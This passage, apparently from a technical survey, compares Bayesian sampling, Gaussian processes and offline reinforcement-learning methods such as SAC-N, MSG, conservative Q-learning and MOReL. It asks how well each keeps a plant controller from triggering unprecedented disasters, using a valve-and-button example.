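Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the posterior by treating the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. The particle gets a random push and slides for a while. Its new position becomes the next sample if it passes a check that prevents bias in the sampling. Given unlimited time, the samples follow the true posterior.

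In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks using 512 of Google's specialised chips. For a small image classifier, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and every step used the full training set. The 720 samples they kept required as much computation as 60 million passes through the data.

On familiar test images, the sampled networks' combined predictions were more accurate than those of an ensemble of 50. The sampled networks were also slightly better at detecting images unlike those in the training data. Ensembles came closer to the sampler's predictions than mean-field inference did, which is some evidence that they are the better of the approximations that need less computation.

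But 720 fair draws would have only about a 1 in 2,900 chance of including the disaster hypothesis in the 20-bit case. Izmailov and colleagues also note that a single run is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. To do so in the two-peaked example, the particle would have to cross values of $w_{AB}$ about $10^{23}$ times less probable than the top of the large peak.

The sampled networks did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that their accuracy was 44% on heavily pixelated images, compared with 69% for one ordinary network. On clean images, the sampled networks were over five points better than the ordinary network.

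They traced the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. In a standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so their inputs are always 0. As with $w_{AB}$, fair posterior samples give the weights on those inputs random values from the prior, and ordinary training sets them to 0. When noise brightens the corner pixels, the sampled networks multiply it by random weights, while the ordinary network multiplies it by 0.

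The plant's never-pressed button is the same kind of input. If the weight on that input keeps a wide prior, some sampled networks predict a very low reward for pressing the button. So the random weights that worsen a classifier's averaged predictions also produce the disagreement that a pessimistic controller relies on. They also make the controller cautious about harmless novelties, such as a smear on a camera lens.

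Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights close to 0 along directions in which the training inputs never vary. The prior greatly improved accuracy on many corrupted images, but using it in the plant would be a mistake. If it cut the standard deviation of the button's weight from 0.25 to 0.01, a sampled network would predict that pressing the button lowers the reward by 0.5 only if that weight were drawn 50 standard deviations from its mean.

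### Lost in inference, or missing from the prior

A hypothesis can be missing from the samples for two reasons. The inference method can miss part of the posterior, as variational inference misses the small peak. Or the prior may give the hypothesis so little probability that even a perfect sampler would hardly ever draw it, as happens with a bell-curve prior on $w_{AB}$ with a standard deviation of 0.1.

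| Method | $w_{AB}$ under a bell-curve prior of width 0.25 | $w_{AB}$ under the two-peaked prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble or dropout | Always 0 | 0, unless the weight starts near −1 |
| Mean-field inference | The prior's full spread | The large peak only |
| One Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run | The prior's full spread | Whichever peak the run starts on |

More computation or a better algorithm can fix poor inference, but fixing a poor prior requires a different model. In the three-weight model, engineers can add a peak to the prior at −1. In a real network, no single weight represents "these two valves interact", so they would have to work out which combinations of millions of weights represent it.

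Changing the shape of the prior may not help much. Izmailov and colleagues tried three shapes in their sampling study, on a network that classifies film reviews, and accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. They take this as a sign that the network's architecture matters more than the prior over its weights. But the test used ordinary reviews, so it is weak evidence about rare hypotheses.

### Cohen's Gaussian process

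Cohen responded to the need for better uncertainty estimates by developing a faster kind of Gaussian process, which his thesis presents alongside the pessimistic agent and the imitator. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions, without using network weights. Its kernel, $k(x,x')$, specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. With a constant prior mean $m$ and recorded outcomes $y$, the prediction at a new input $x$ has mean and variance

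$$\mu(x)=m+k_x^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}(y-m)$$

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x+\lambda$$

Here $k_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the recorded inputs, $K$ lists those among the recorded inputs, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance. If $x is unlike any recorded input, $k_x$ is close to 0, and the mean and variance are close to their prior values. These formulas give the exact posterior, so they avoid the omissions that sampling can cause.

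Inverting the matrix takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of records, roughly $10^{18}$ for a million records. Cohen, Daulton and Osborne (2022), in *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels*, avoid this by writing each input as a string of $q$ bits and placing it on a branching tree. The kernel depends on how many leading bits two inputs share:

$$k(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{q}w_i\,[\text{the first } i \text{ bits of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree}]$$

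The weights $w_i$ are at least 0. Records with the same leading bits form nested groups, so a computer can invert the matrix level by level, from the smallest groups to the largest. For $n$ records, the time grows roughly as $n\log n$.

For the plant, let the three bits record the button, valve A and valve B, in that order, and give each bit an equal weight. Suppose the prior mean is 0.5, the prior standard deviation is 0.25, and there are enough records to make the noise negligible. A cautious controller could rate each action by its mean minus two standard deviations:

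| Action | Bits | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve A alone | 010 | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| Both valves | 011 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Button | 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The controller keeps to one valve. The joint opening has a smaller standard deviation than the button because it shares its first two bits with the records of valve A alone.

The formula gives every untried action a lower bound, so it avoids the gaps that a ten-member ensemble can leave by chance among the 45 untested valve pairs. With ten valve bits of equal weight, the lower bound is about 0 for opening valves 1 and 2 together and about 0.3 for valves 9 and 10. All 45 bounds are below 0.5, but how low each one is depends on the order of the bits.

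Cohen and colleagues compared the tree kernel with three established methods on 12 datasets. Averaging 20 trees with different bit orders gave the best probabilities for test data on six datasets. On the largest dataset, which has 1.3 million records, this method took about two hours on one graphics card, compared with an estimated nine and a half hours for the Matérn kernel. But on one dataset, the method's typical error was almost six times the Matérn kernel's. The test records came from the same datasets as the training records, so the results don't show how reliable the bounds are for unprecedented events.

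### What the tree can miss

Cohen and colleagues choose the bit order and weights that make the training data most probable. This could remove the controller's caution about the valves. Every recorded reward is 0.5 and every record has the button bit at 0, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on the button bit. The tree then treats all actions without the button as the same. The standard deviation for opening both valves falls to about 0, so the controller has no reason to prefer one valve to two. Inference is still exact, but the fitted prior all but rules out a bad interaction between the valves. Engineers could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for every bit.

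The tree can also respond to small changes in input that would barely affect a smooth function. In the earlier example, a pipe bursts at 90% of capacity and the records stop at 89%. With eight equally weighted bits for the flow, these two readings share only their first five bits. The standard deviation at 90% is then at least 61% of its prior value, which puts the lower bound below 0.2.

But Cohen and colleagues use fewer bits per input when there are many inputs. With 90 inputs, each gets two bits, so every flow from 75% to 100% of capacity looks identical to the controller. Records at 80% would then make it as confident at 99% as at 80%.

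A Gaussian process can't represent a distinction that its inputs leave out, whatever kernel it uses. If the input bits describe only the current valve positions, it can't represent a danger that depends on which valve opened first. It also can't represent a permanent loss, because a plant ruined yesterday may have the same valve positions today as a working one.

Predicting an action's total future reward, instead of its reward at the next step, would account for a permanent loss. Such values are harder to learn, since programs usually estimate the value of one state from the estimated value of the next. Osband and colleagues show how this can erase the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose the value of the state that follows the joint opening is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a program fits a bell curve to that value by minimising squared error, and treats the fitted value and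 the target as independent, the best fit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0. The lower bound for opening both valves then rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

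## Offline methods that lower the value of unfamiliar actions

Offline learners also estimate values from other estimated values, and they can't correct their mistakes by trying things out. They tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from their records, so researchers have developed methods that lower those estimates. The resulting behaviour can look a lot like pessimism about the unknown, even though one of the best-known methods uses no hypotheses.

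### Why the learner overrates untried actions

Most of these programs train a critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. The state is whatever the program knows about the present situation, such as a set of sensor readings. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

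$$y=(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy would choose next. (Most papers leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which only changes the scale.) Meanwhile, the policy learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly.

The action $a'$ need not appear in the records. Suppose the critic's estimate for opening both valves is 0.8, so the policy selects that action at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for an ordinary step with one valve open becomes 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.80, although keeping to one valve is worth only 0.5. A bad estimate for an untried action has inflated the value of a familiar one. Because the same network produces both values, the inflated value can push the bad estimate higher.

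Rarely tried actions cause a similar problem even when there is only one decision to make. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in its records. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, with noise of standard deviation 1 on each reward. Nine have 10,000 records each and the tenth has one. The tenth has the highest average nearly half the time, and when it does, that average is about 0.8 too high. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the learner's choice depends on the same errors that make the choice look good.

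The damage can be severe. Researchers often test offline methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On records of a one-legged robot hopping with mediocre skill, a program that imitates the recorded behaviour scores 54. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that normally collects new experience as it learns, scores 0.8 when it learns only from the same records. Both figures come from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021).

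### The lowest of many critics

In SAC-N, An and colleagues train $N$ critics instead of the usual two and use the lowest estimate, both in the target and when improving the policy. The critics' estimates are close for recorded actions because all the critics are trained on the same targets. Their estimates differ more for other actions, so taking the minimum lowers those values more.

This looks like the pessimistic agent's minimum over its posterior set. But if the critics' estimates follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

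$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j\le N}Q_j\Big]\approx m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Adding critics therefore has much the same effect as subtracting a larger multiple of $\sigma$, and the multiple grows very slowly. In the valve example, where the members' predictions for opening both valves average 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, the minimum would be as follows.

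| Number of critics | Standard deviations below the mean | Lowest value for opening both valves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| 6.3 million | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| about $10^{50}$ | 15 | 0.50 |

Even 6.3 million critics, the number of draws needed in the 20-bit case, would barely help here, because their values all come from the bell curve around 0.80 and not from the disaster hypothesis's separate peak at 0. SAC-N computes a confidence bound, so the critics' disagreement limits how cautious it can be.

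Even for ordinary control tasks, the number of critics that An and colleagues used varied widely:

| Simulated robot | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (runs on two legs) | 10 | 10 |
| Walker (two legs) | 20, or 100 with expert records | 10 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 200 or 500 | 50 |
| Human-like hand | 100 | 20 or 50 |

SAC-N averaged 84.5 across the cheetah, hopper and walker tasks, compared with 16.2 for ordinary SAC and 49.9 for imitation. Five critics or fewer were enough for records that contained everything a robot had tried while learning, but the plant's records are much narrower. Papers still criticize the need for large ensembles, including *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

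SAC-N needs so many critics on the hopper task because their value estimates tend to change in similar ways as an action changes. EDAC, the second method in An and colleagues' paper, adds a term to the training loss that makes these slopes differ more between critics at recorded actions. It scored 85.2, slightly better than SAC-N, with far fewer critics.

This might help with the valves if they can open partway. Suppose valve A is open, and the critics' average value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as valve B goes from shut to fully open. If the critics' slopes have a standard deviation above about 0.2, the lowest value among ten critics falls as B opens, and the controller keeps B shut. The records don't constrain these slopes, because nobody has ever opened B even slightly while A was open.

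It would probably help less with the pipe that bursts at 90% of capacity. The records cover flows up to 89%, so they largely determine the slope of the critics' estimates there, and those estimates would still be similar at 90%.

An and colleagues consider it a strength that their methods don't avoid every unrecorded action. They argue that the agent should be free to choose an unfamiliar action if the critics can predict its value with confidence. Their policies chose actions further from the records than a more restrictive method's policies did, and they scored better. But in the valve example, the failure comes from confidence about an unrecorded action.

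### Giving each critic its own target

All the critics in SAC-N learn from the same target, which contains the lowest next-step estimate. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that this can make some values too high.

Suppose a pump has three evenly spaced speeds, and a critic predicts the value of the untried high speed by extending a straight line through the values of the low and middle speeds. The prediction is twice the middle speed's value minus the low speed's value. If pessimism lowers the low speed's target by 0.1 and leaves the middle speed's target unchanged, the prediction for the high speed rises by 0.1.

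For very wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues work out the penalty that results from many rounds of training. Write $\Delta$ for the critics' random deviations in a single round, and $C$ for the matrix that describes how predictions for the policy's next actions depend on the targets for recorded ones. With $B = 1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$, the two penalties are

$$\text{separate targets: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\Delta)^2\big]}\qquad\qquad\text{shared targets: }B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]}$$

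where the averages run over critics. The left-hand expression can't be negative. The right-hand one can, because $B$ may have negative entries, and a negative penalty is a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small random simulations and set aside any in which the values would diverge. In 221 of them, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one action.

Their own method, MSG, trains each critic on its own next-step estimates. The policy then maximises the average of the critics minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Using separate estimates makes each critic a little more like a world-model, because each has a single account of the future. MSG compares these accounts at the end, as in the definition of pessimistic value.

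The separate targets mattered most in the maze tasks, where a four-legged robot has to learn to cross a maze from records of it running along other paths. In one of the largest mazes, MSG scored 72.6 with 64 critics and 46.8 with four, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier method listed. With shared targets, the robot failed the harder mazes completely. Ensembles that use less compute because their members share most of one network failed at most settings.

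MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations. Under the bell-curve formula, subtracting eight corresponds to taking the minimum of about $10^{15}$ critics. That would lower the value of opening both valves only to 0.64, so the plant controller would still open both.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that the ensemble wasn't enough when the records were narrow, for instance when they showed only an expert's actions. They believe critics that have never been trained on bad actions can't estimate their value. For narrow records, the researchers added a penalty, adapted from conservative Q-learning, that directly lowers the value of actions the policy would choose over the recorded ones.

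### How conservative Q-learning works

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the ordinary critic and change only its training loss:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of records, and $\mu$ is a rule for choosing which actions to penalise (not the true world-model, which has the same symbol elsewhere). Each part of the loss has a separate job:

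- The average over $\mu$ lowers the critic's values for the actions that $\mu$ picks in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues have $\mu$ favour the actions with the highest current values, since those are the ones a policy would exploit.
- The subtracted average raises the values of recorded actions, so an action that is as common in the records as it is under $\mu$ gets no net push.
- The squared error holds recorded actions near their usual targets.
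- The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the version Kumar and colleagues tested most, the first average becomes $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, which is close to the highest value when one action's value is much higher than the others.

The method penalises whatever falls outside the data support (the states and actions in the records). It has no set of hypotheses or measure of disagreement, and it does not represent any reason why such an action might be bad.

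Kumar and colleagues prove that the critic doesn't overestimate the policy's value. Let $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ be the share of records in state $s$ in which somebody took action $a$, and let $\pi$ be the policy under evaluation. The size of the penalty in each state depends on

$$D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

The critic's estimate is at most the true value, minus $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of this quantity along the policy's path, plus an allowance for sampling error. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true value when $\alpha$ is large enough for the subtracted term to cancel the allowance. With more records, the allowance shrinks and a smaller $\alpha$ is enough.

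The theorem requires that $\mu$ match the policy and that the critic be able to store each value exactly, as a table does. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear critics and some idealised networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. The bound applies to the average value of the policy's actions in a state, so the critic may still overrate individual actions.

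For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action appears in the records of every recorded state. Nobody has pressed the plant's button, so calculating $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ for it would mean dividing by zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover untried actions, which matter most to a pessimistic agent, although the training loss does penalise the button.

The lower bound held in practice on the three hopping tasks that Kumar and colleagues checked. On one dataset, conservative Q-learning underestimated the policy's value by about 7. The lowest estimate from 20 critics was too high by 885,000, and the lowest from two critics was too high by 26 trillion. An and colleagues needed at least 200 critics for their results on hopping tasks, so 20 may have been too few.

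### The button and the two valves

Suppose the critic is a table with separate entries for valve A, valve B and the button, which nobody has tried. The records contain 10,000 steps with each valve open alone, and the target for both valves stays at 0.5. The critic initially values the button at 0.8. With $\alpha = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, the penalty pushes the button's value below that of the valves after six training steps and below 0 within about 30. The value then keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

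The controller therefore does not press the button, just as it would not with the disaster hypothesis $\mu_E$ in its posterior set. This result does not depend on a large sample, a lucky random start or the length of the event's description. The three-weight model also does better than it did with ensembles. Ordinary training left $w_{AB}$ at 0, but the penalty on the joint opening pushes that weight down, and fitting the single-valve records does not push it back up.

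If the mentor presses the button once and the plant goes on earning reward, the exact agent drops $\mu_E$ immediately. But one safe press among 20,001 records leaves the button's value in the table critic at about −6.6, because the penalty depends on how common an action is in the records.

Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues (2021), in *PEBL*, object that conservative Q-learning uses the concentration of the data as a proxy for information, and so belongs with methods that keep a policy close to past behaviour. An action that makes up 1% of a million records has 10,000 examples, which should be plenty to judge it. But $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ is 99 for a policy that always takes that action, compared with 1 for a policy that always takes an action that makes up half the records. *PEBL* instead penalises disagreement among critics with random prior functions, and this disagreement can shrink once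 there is enough evidence.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows a related effect, in which conservative Q-learning performed worse on mixtures of expert and random behaviour as the random share grew. If expert actions make up a tenth of the records, a policy that always acts like the expert has a $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ of 9, purely because the expert is outnumbered.

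For the valves, the outcome depends on how the controller's state is defined. Suppose the controller moves one valve at a time, valve A is already open, and it must choose whether to open valve B.

The records contain many steps with valve A open, but none in which somebody then opened B. If the state includes the valve positions, opening B while A is open is a state-action pair that never appears in the data, so the penalty lowers its value, as it did for the button.

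Now suppose the state contains only the pipe pressure, which is 5 bar. In the records, people often opened B at 5 bar, always with A closed, and earned 0.5 each time. The critic receives the same state and action as in those records, so it values opening B at 0.5, and the loss treats the action as familiar. Adding more critics wouldn't help, because they would all fit the same records and give the same value.

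| Proposed action | Does it look new to the critic? | Effect of the penalty | Value under $\mu_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | Yes | Value falls below 0.5 | 0 |
| Open B while A is open, state includes valve positions | Yes | Value falls below 0.5 | 0 |
| Open B while A is open, state is the pressure only | No | Value stays near 0.5 | 0 |

The exact agent avoids this mistake because its events are sets of whole histories, and each history includes the earlier action that opened A. Engineers could give the critic the whole history too, but then a tabular critic would have no repeated states to learn from. A neural network would have to generalise from similar histories, and it might treat "B opened after A" as similar to "B opened".

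Even a complete list of valve positions leaves out events that are new sequences of familiar steps. Suppose the operators have often run the plant hot and often flushed it with cold water, but have always waited an hour in between. If the state includes the temperature but not how long ago it was high, flushing straight after a hot run could look familiar. Offline learning is valuable partly because it can join pieces of recorded behaviour in new ways, which is how the robot in the maze succeeds. Penalising every new combination would remove that ability, but a method that permits them all can cause unprecedented events while staying within the data support.

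The penalty also leaves a gap after something has gone wrong, because the loss applies it only in recorded states. If a fault opens B while A is open, the controller is in a state that no record contains, where training has never directly lowered any action's value. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may perform worse when it meets new states. Conservative Q-learning has no zero condition for handing control to a mentor, so it picks whichever action its critic extrapolates to be best.

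### How large the penalty has to be

In the table critic, the button's value can fall without changing any other value. A network uses the same weights for many actions, so lowering the value of an untried action may also lower the values of familiar ones, which the squared error penalizes.

A critic with only the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ can't represent an interaction between the valves, so it has to rate opening both at twice the value of opening one. With $\alpha = 1$, minimizing the loss gives about 0.14 for one valve and 0.27 for both. The penalty has cut the value of opening both valves from 1.0 to about 0.27, but the controller still opens both because that value is higher than the value for one. Opening one valve gets the higher rating only when $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5, and the critic then rates it below 0, even though it earned 0.5 in 20,000 records.

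A deep network is more flexible than this, but it is still hard to know in advance how strong the penalty should be. Kumar and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ automatically in their robot experiments and fix it by hand for video games. When An and colleagues reran the method, they mostly chose between $\alpha = 5$ and $\alpha = 10$ and couldn't fully reproduce its published results on the robotic hand.

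Researchers typically choose such settings by running the finished policies in a simulator and comparing their scores. This can favour a weak penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues got their best result in one of the largest mazes with no extra penalty, and found that leaving it out was usually better across the mazes than making it too large. If no simulator of the plant includes the danger, the engineers might find out that $\alpha$ was too small only when both valves opened.

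The exact agent needs no such adjustment for each action, because if any hypothesis in its posterior set predicts disaster, the agent assigns the action a low value, however high its value under the other models. The operators only have to choose $\beta$.

### Two different promises

Offline pessimism has a theory of its own, and some of it is strong. Jin and colleagues study a learner that estimates the value of each action and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$. They call $\Gamma$ an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least $1-\xi$, it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action at once. Any result below 0 becomes 0. They then prove that, with the same probability, the learned policy's shortfall is limited:

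$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ is the best possible one, and the sum runs over the $H$ steps of an episode. The average is over the path of the best policy, so poor coverage of bad actions in the records doesn't loosen the bound. If the records cover what the best policy does, the learned policy comes close to optimal, and its shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

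When rewards and transitions are linear in known features $\phi$, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

$$\Gamma(s,a)=b\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\Lambda$ adds up the features of all recorded steps, plus a small constant, and $b$ is a scale that the theorem supplies up to an unspecified constant factor. (Their paper writes $\beta$ for $b$.)

In the valve example, the features are $a$, $b$ and $ab$, as in the three-weight model, but rescaled to meet the theorem's conditions. With a single decision, 10,000 records of each valve alone, $\xi = 1\%$ and the unspecified factor set to 1, the penalty is about 0.12 for one valve and 7 for both. One valve scores 0.38 and both score 0, the same value that $\mu_E$ gives.

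If the features leave out $ab$, the penalty for opening both valves falls to about 0.11. The learner predicts a reward of 1.0 for opening both, subtracts the penalty to get 0.89, and opens them. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, and without $ab$ it isn't.

But even with the right features, Jin and colleagues' guarantee differs from Cohen and Hutter's. If keeping to one valve is the best policy, the bound limits the average shortfall to 0.24. If opening both valves earns 0 instead of 0.5, a policy could do so 48% of the time and still be within that bound. Jin and colleagues' algorithm wouldn't do this, because its particular penalty and features give the joint opening a score of 0, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.

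Conversely, if opening both valves is actually safe and earns 1.0, the bound on the shortfall is about 14, which is useless because rewards can't exceed 1. The learner keeps opening only one valve and misses the better plan. The records never improve because there is no mentor to try that plan first. Cohen and Hutter's agent gives up the same reward at first but can recover it by deferring to a mentor.

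Kumar and colleagues' guarantee also concerns average reward. They prove that, with high probability, conservative Q-learning does at least as well as the behaviour in the records, minus an error term that shrinks with more data. A policy that earns a little more on ordinary days could satisfy this guarantee and still occasionally cause something that has never happened before.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence in the same way. If a policy matched the expert in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and scored 0 in the other, its average would fall by only 0.01 points. An and colleagues report scores averaged over four training runs, with variations of around one point even on many of the stable tasks, so a failure that rare would not be noticeable.

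### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another reason to be careful with these scores. It reports that offline learners can do well even when their training rewards are wrong. The "survival instinct" is a learner's tendency to stay where it has data, which pessimism encourages. If the data mostly show sensible behaviour, a learner that stays close to them will behave sensibly whatever the reward labels are.

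This gives the plant some protection. If the operators never opened both valves together and the state includes the valve positions, a conservative learner may keep to one valve even if somebody has mislabelled the rewards. A mentor who avoids opening both together out of habit protects the exact agent in much the same way.

The protection depends on how people collected the records. If the operators sometimes ran the plant dangerously without harm, the data include those actions, and the penalty does little to discourage them. According to the paper, even the right reward may not lead to the right behaviour when the data are biased in the wrong direction.

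It suggests separating these effects by training each method again on wrong rewards and comparing the scores. Engineers could run this test on the plant controller by relabelling its records so that every step earns the same reward. If the controller still kept to one valve, they would know that its caution came from the records. The test wouldn't show how the controller would behave if the critic mistook a new danger for something the operators do every day.

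## Offline methods that write a disaster into the learned world-model

Conservative Q-learning lowers the value of an unfamiliar action without predicting what the action would cause. Model-based methods instead train networks on the records to predict the next state and reward, then train a policy on imagined sequences of steps, called rollouts, inside this learned world-model. Before training the policy, engineers can add a disaster to the world-model wherever it seems unreliable. The policy then learns to avoid those places, much as the exact agent avoids whatever leads to zero reward under $\mu_E$.

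### A halt state where the networks disagree

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, sort every combination of state and action into known and unknown. A known action has the consequences that the learned model $\hat P$ predicts. An unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, which the planner can never leave and which pays $-\kappa$ at every step:

$$\hat P_p(\cdot\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s=\text{HALT}\\[2pt] \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

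In practice, an action is unknown if an ensemble of four learned models disagrees about its outcome by more than some threshold.

With $\kappa = 0$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is a disaster hypothesis built by hand. It follows the learned model until the controller takes an action that the ensemble disagrees about (event $E$), and then predicts zero reward forever. The action that leads to HALT still earns its own reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction, with exactly zero reward in the final state.

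Engineers who build the hypothesis by hand don't need 6.3 million draws to find it, because the planner always works inside it. One halt state also covers every flagged action, like the broad hypothesis that anything new leads to disaster. If the mentor safely opens valves A and C together, the model still predicts disaster for A and B as long as the networks disagree about that pair.

But the exact agent has a disaster hypothesis for every event that is simple enough to compute, while MOReL has one only for the events that its detector flags. MOReL can also lose a flag without any evidence that the event is safe. The exact agent's disaster hypothesis $\mu_E$ loses weight relative to the true model only if $E$ happens and the plant survives. In MOReL, extra training on single-valve records may lead the networks to agree about opening the valves together, and the halt state then no longer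 applies to that action, even though nobody has ever tried it.

MOReL also has no mentor. If a fault leaves only the joint opening and the button available, and the detector flags both, every plan leads to HALT. The exact agent would defer to its mentor, but a MOReL planner picks the action with the higher predicted reward on the way to HALT. If the model predicts a reward of 0.8 for the joint opening and 0.4 for the button, the planner opens both valves.

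### What the theorem takes for granted

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a plan can't look much better in the pessimistic world than it really is. Write $\hat V^{\pi}$ for a policy's value in the world with the halt state and $V^{\pi}$ for its true value. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, a halt reward of $-1$ and a known starting state, their theorem becomes

$$V^{\pi}-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]\ \le\ \hat V^{\pi}\ \le\ V^{\pi}+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

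where $T$ is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real world, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the model may have on a known action. The error is the total variation distance, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true world give to any set of outcomes.

The theorem depends on how the detector decides that an action is known. Kidambi and colleagues count an action as known only if an error of at most $\varepsilon$ "can be guaranteed". Nobody has ever opened both valves, so without further assumptions no error bound can be guaranteed for that action, and a detector that met this definition would send the controller to HALT. The proof assumes such a detector, and building one is the hard part of the valve problem.

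Even with a perfect detector, the model can miss rare disasters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error term is $198\varepsilon$, so keeping it below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most about 0.0005. A known action could then have a 0.05% chance of ruining the plant while the model assigns that outcome zero probability. A controller that took the action 1,000 times would have a 39% chance of ruining the plant. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average discounted reward.

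Because of the method's caution, the bound on the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy includes the term $2\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, with the expectation taken under the best policy. If the best policy first does something unknown after 500 steps, this term is only about 0.013. If it opens both valves immediately, the term is 2, which is the whole range of possible values, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Kidambi and colleagues also show that no offline method can do much better in the worst case. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves a performance guarantee for a variant of MOReL whose set of known actions is easier to construct.

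### How engineers set the threshold

The practical detector measures the largest difference between any two of the four networks' predictions. Kidambi and colleagues compute this disagreement for every recorded step and set the threshold at the mean plus some number of standard deviations. They tune that number in steps of 5, between zero and the value at which the threshold equals the largest of these disagreements.

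Suppose the disagreement on recorded steps in the plant averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The earlier ensemble predicts 0.78, 0.8 and 0.83 for opening both valves, a disagreement of 0.05. If the threshold is the mean, the detector flags the joint opening, but it also flags every recorded step with above-average disagreement. The next setting raises the threshold to 0.07, five standard deviations above the mean, and the joint opening counts as known because its disagreement is below that.

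A test on the one-legged hopping robot shows why engineers would be tempted by a loose setting. In this test, an unknown action simply ended the episode, with no extra penalty:

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the records | Value in the pessimistic world | Value in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
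| No halt state | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without the halt state, the learned model predicted 30% more reward than the policy earned, so halting does prevent some overestimates. But the best threshold was just high enough to flag nothing in the records, and the strictest one gave the worst policy. In the plant, the setting that worked best on hopper would probably fail to flag the joint opening. Disagreement about the joint opening is three standard deviations above the mean, and a few of the 20,000 recorded steps would normally exceed that, so a threshold that flags none of them would be too high to flag the joint opening.

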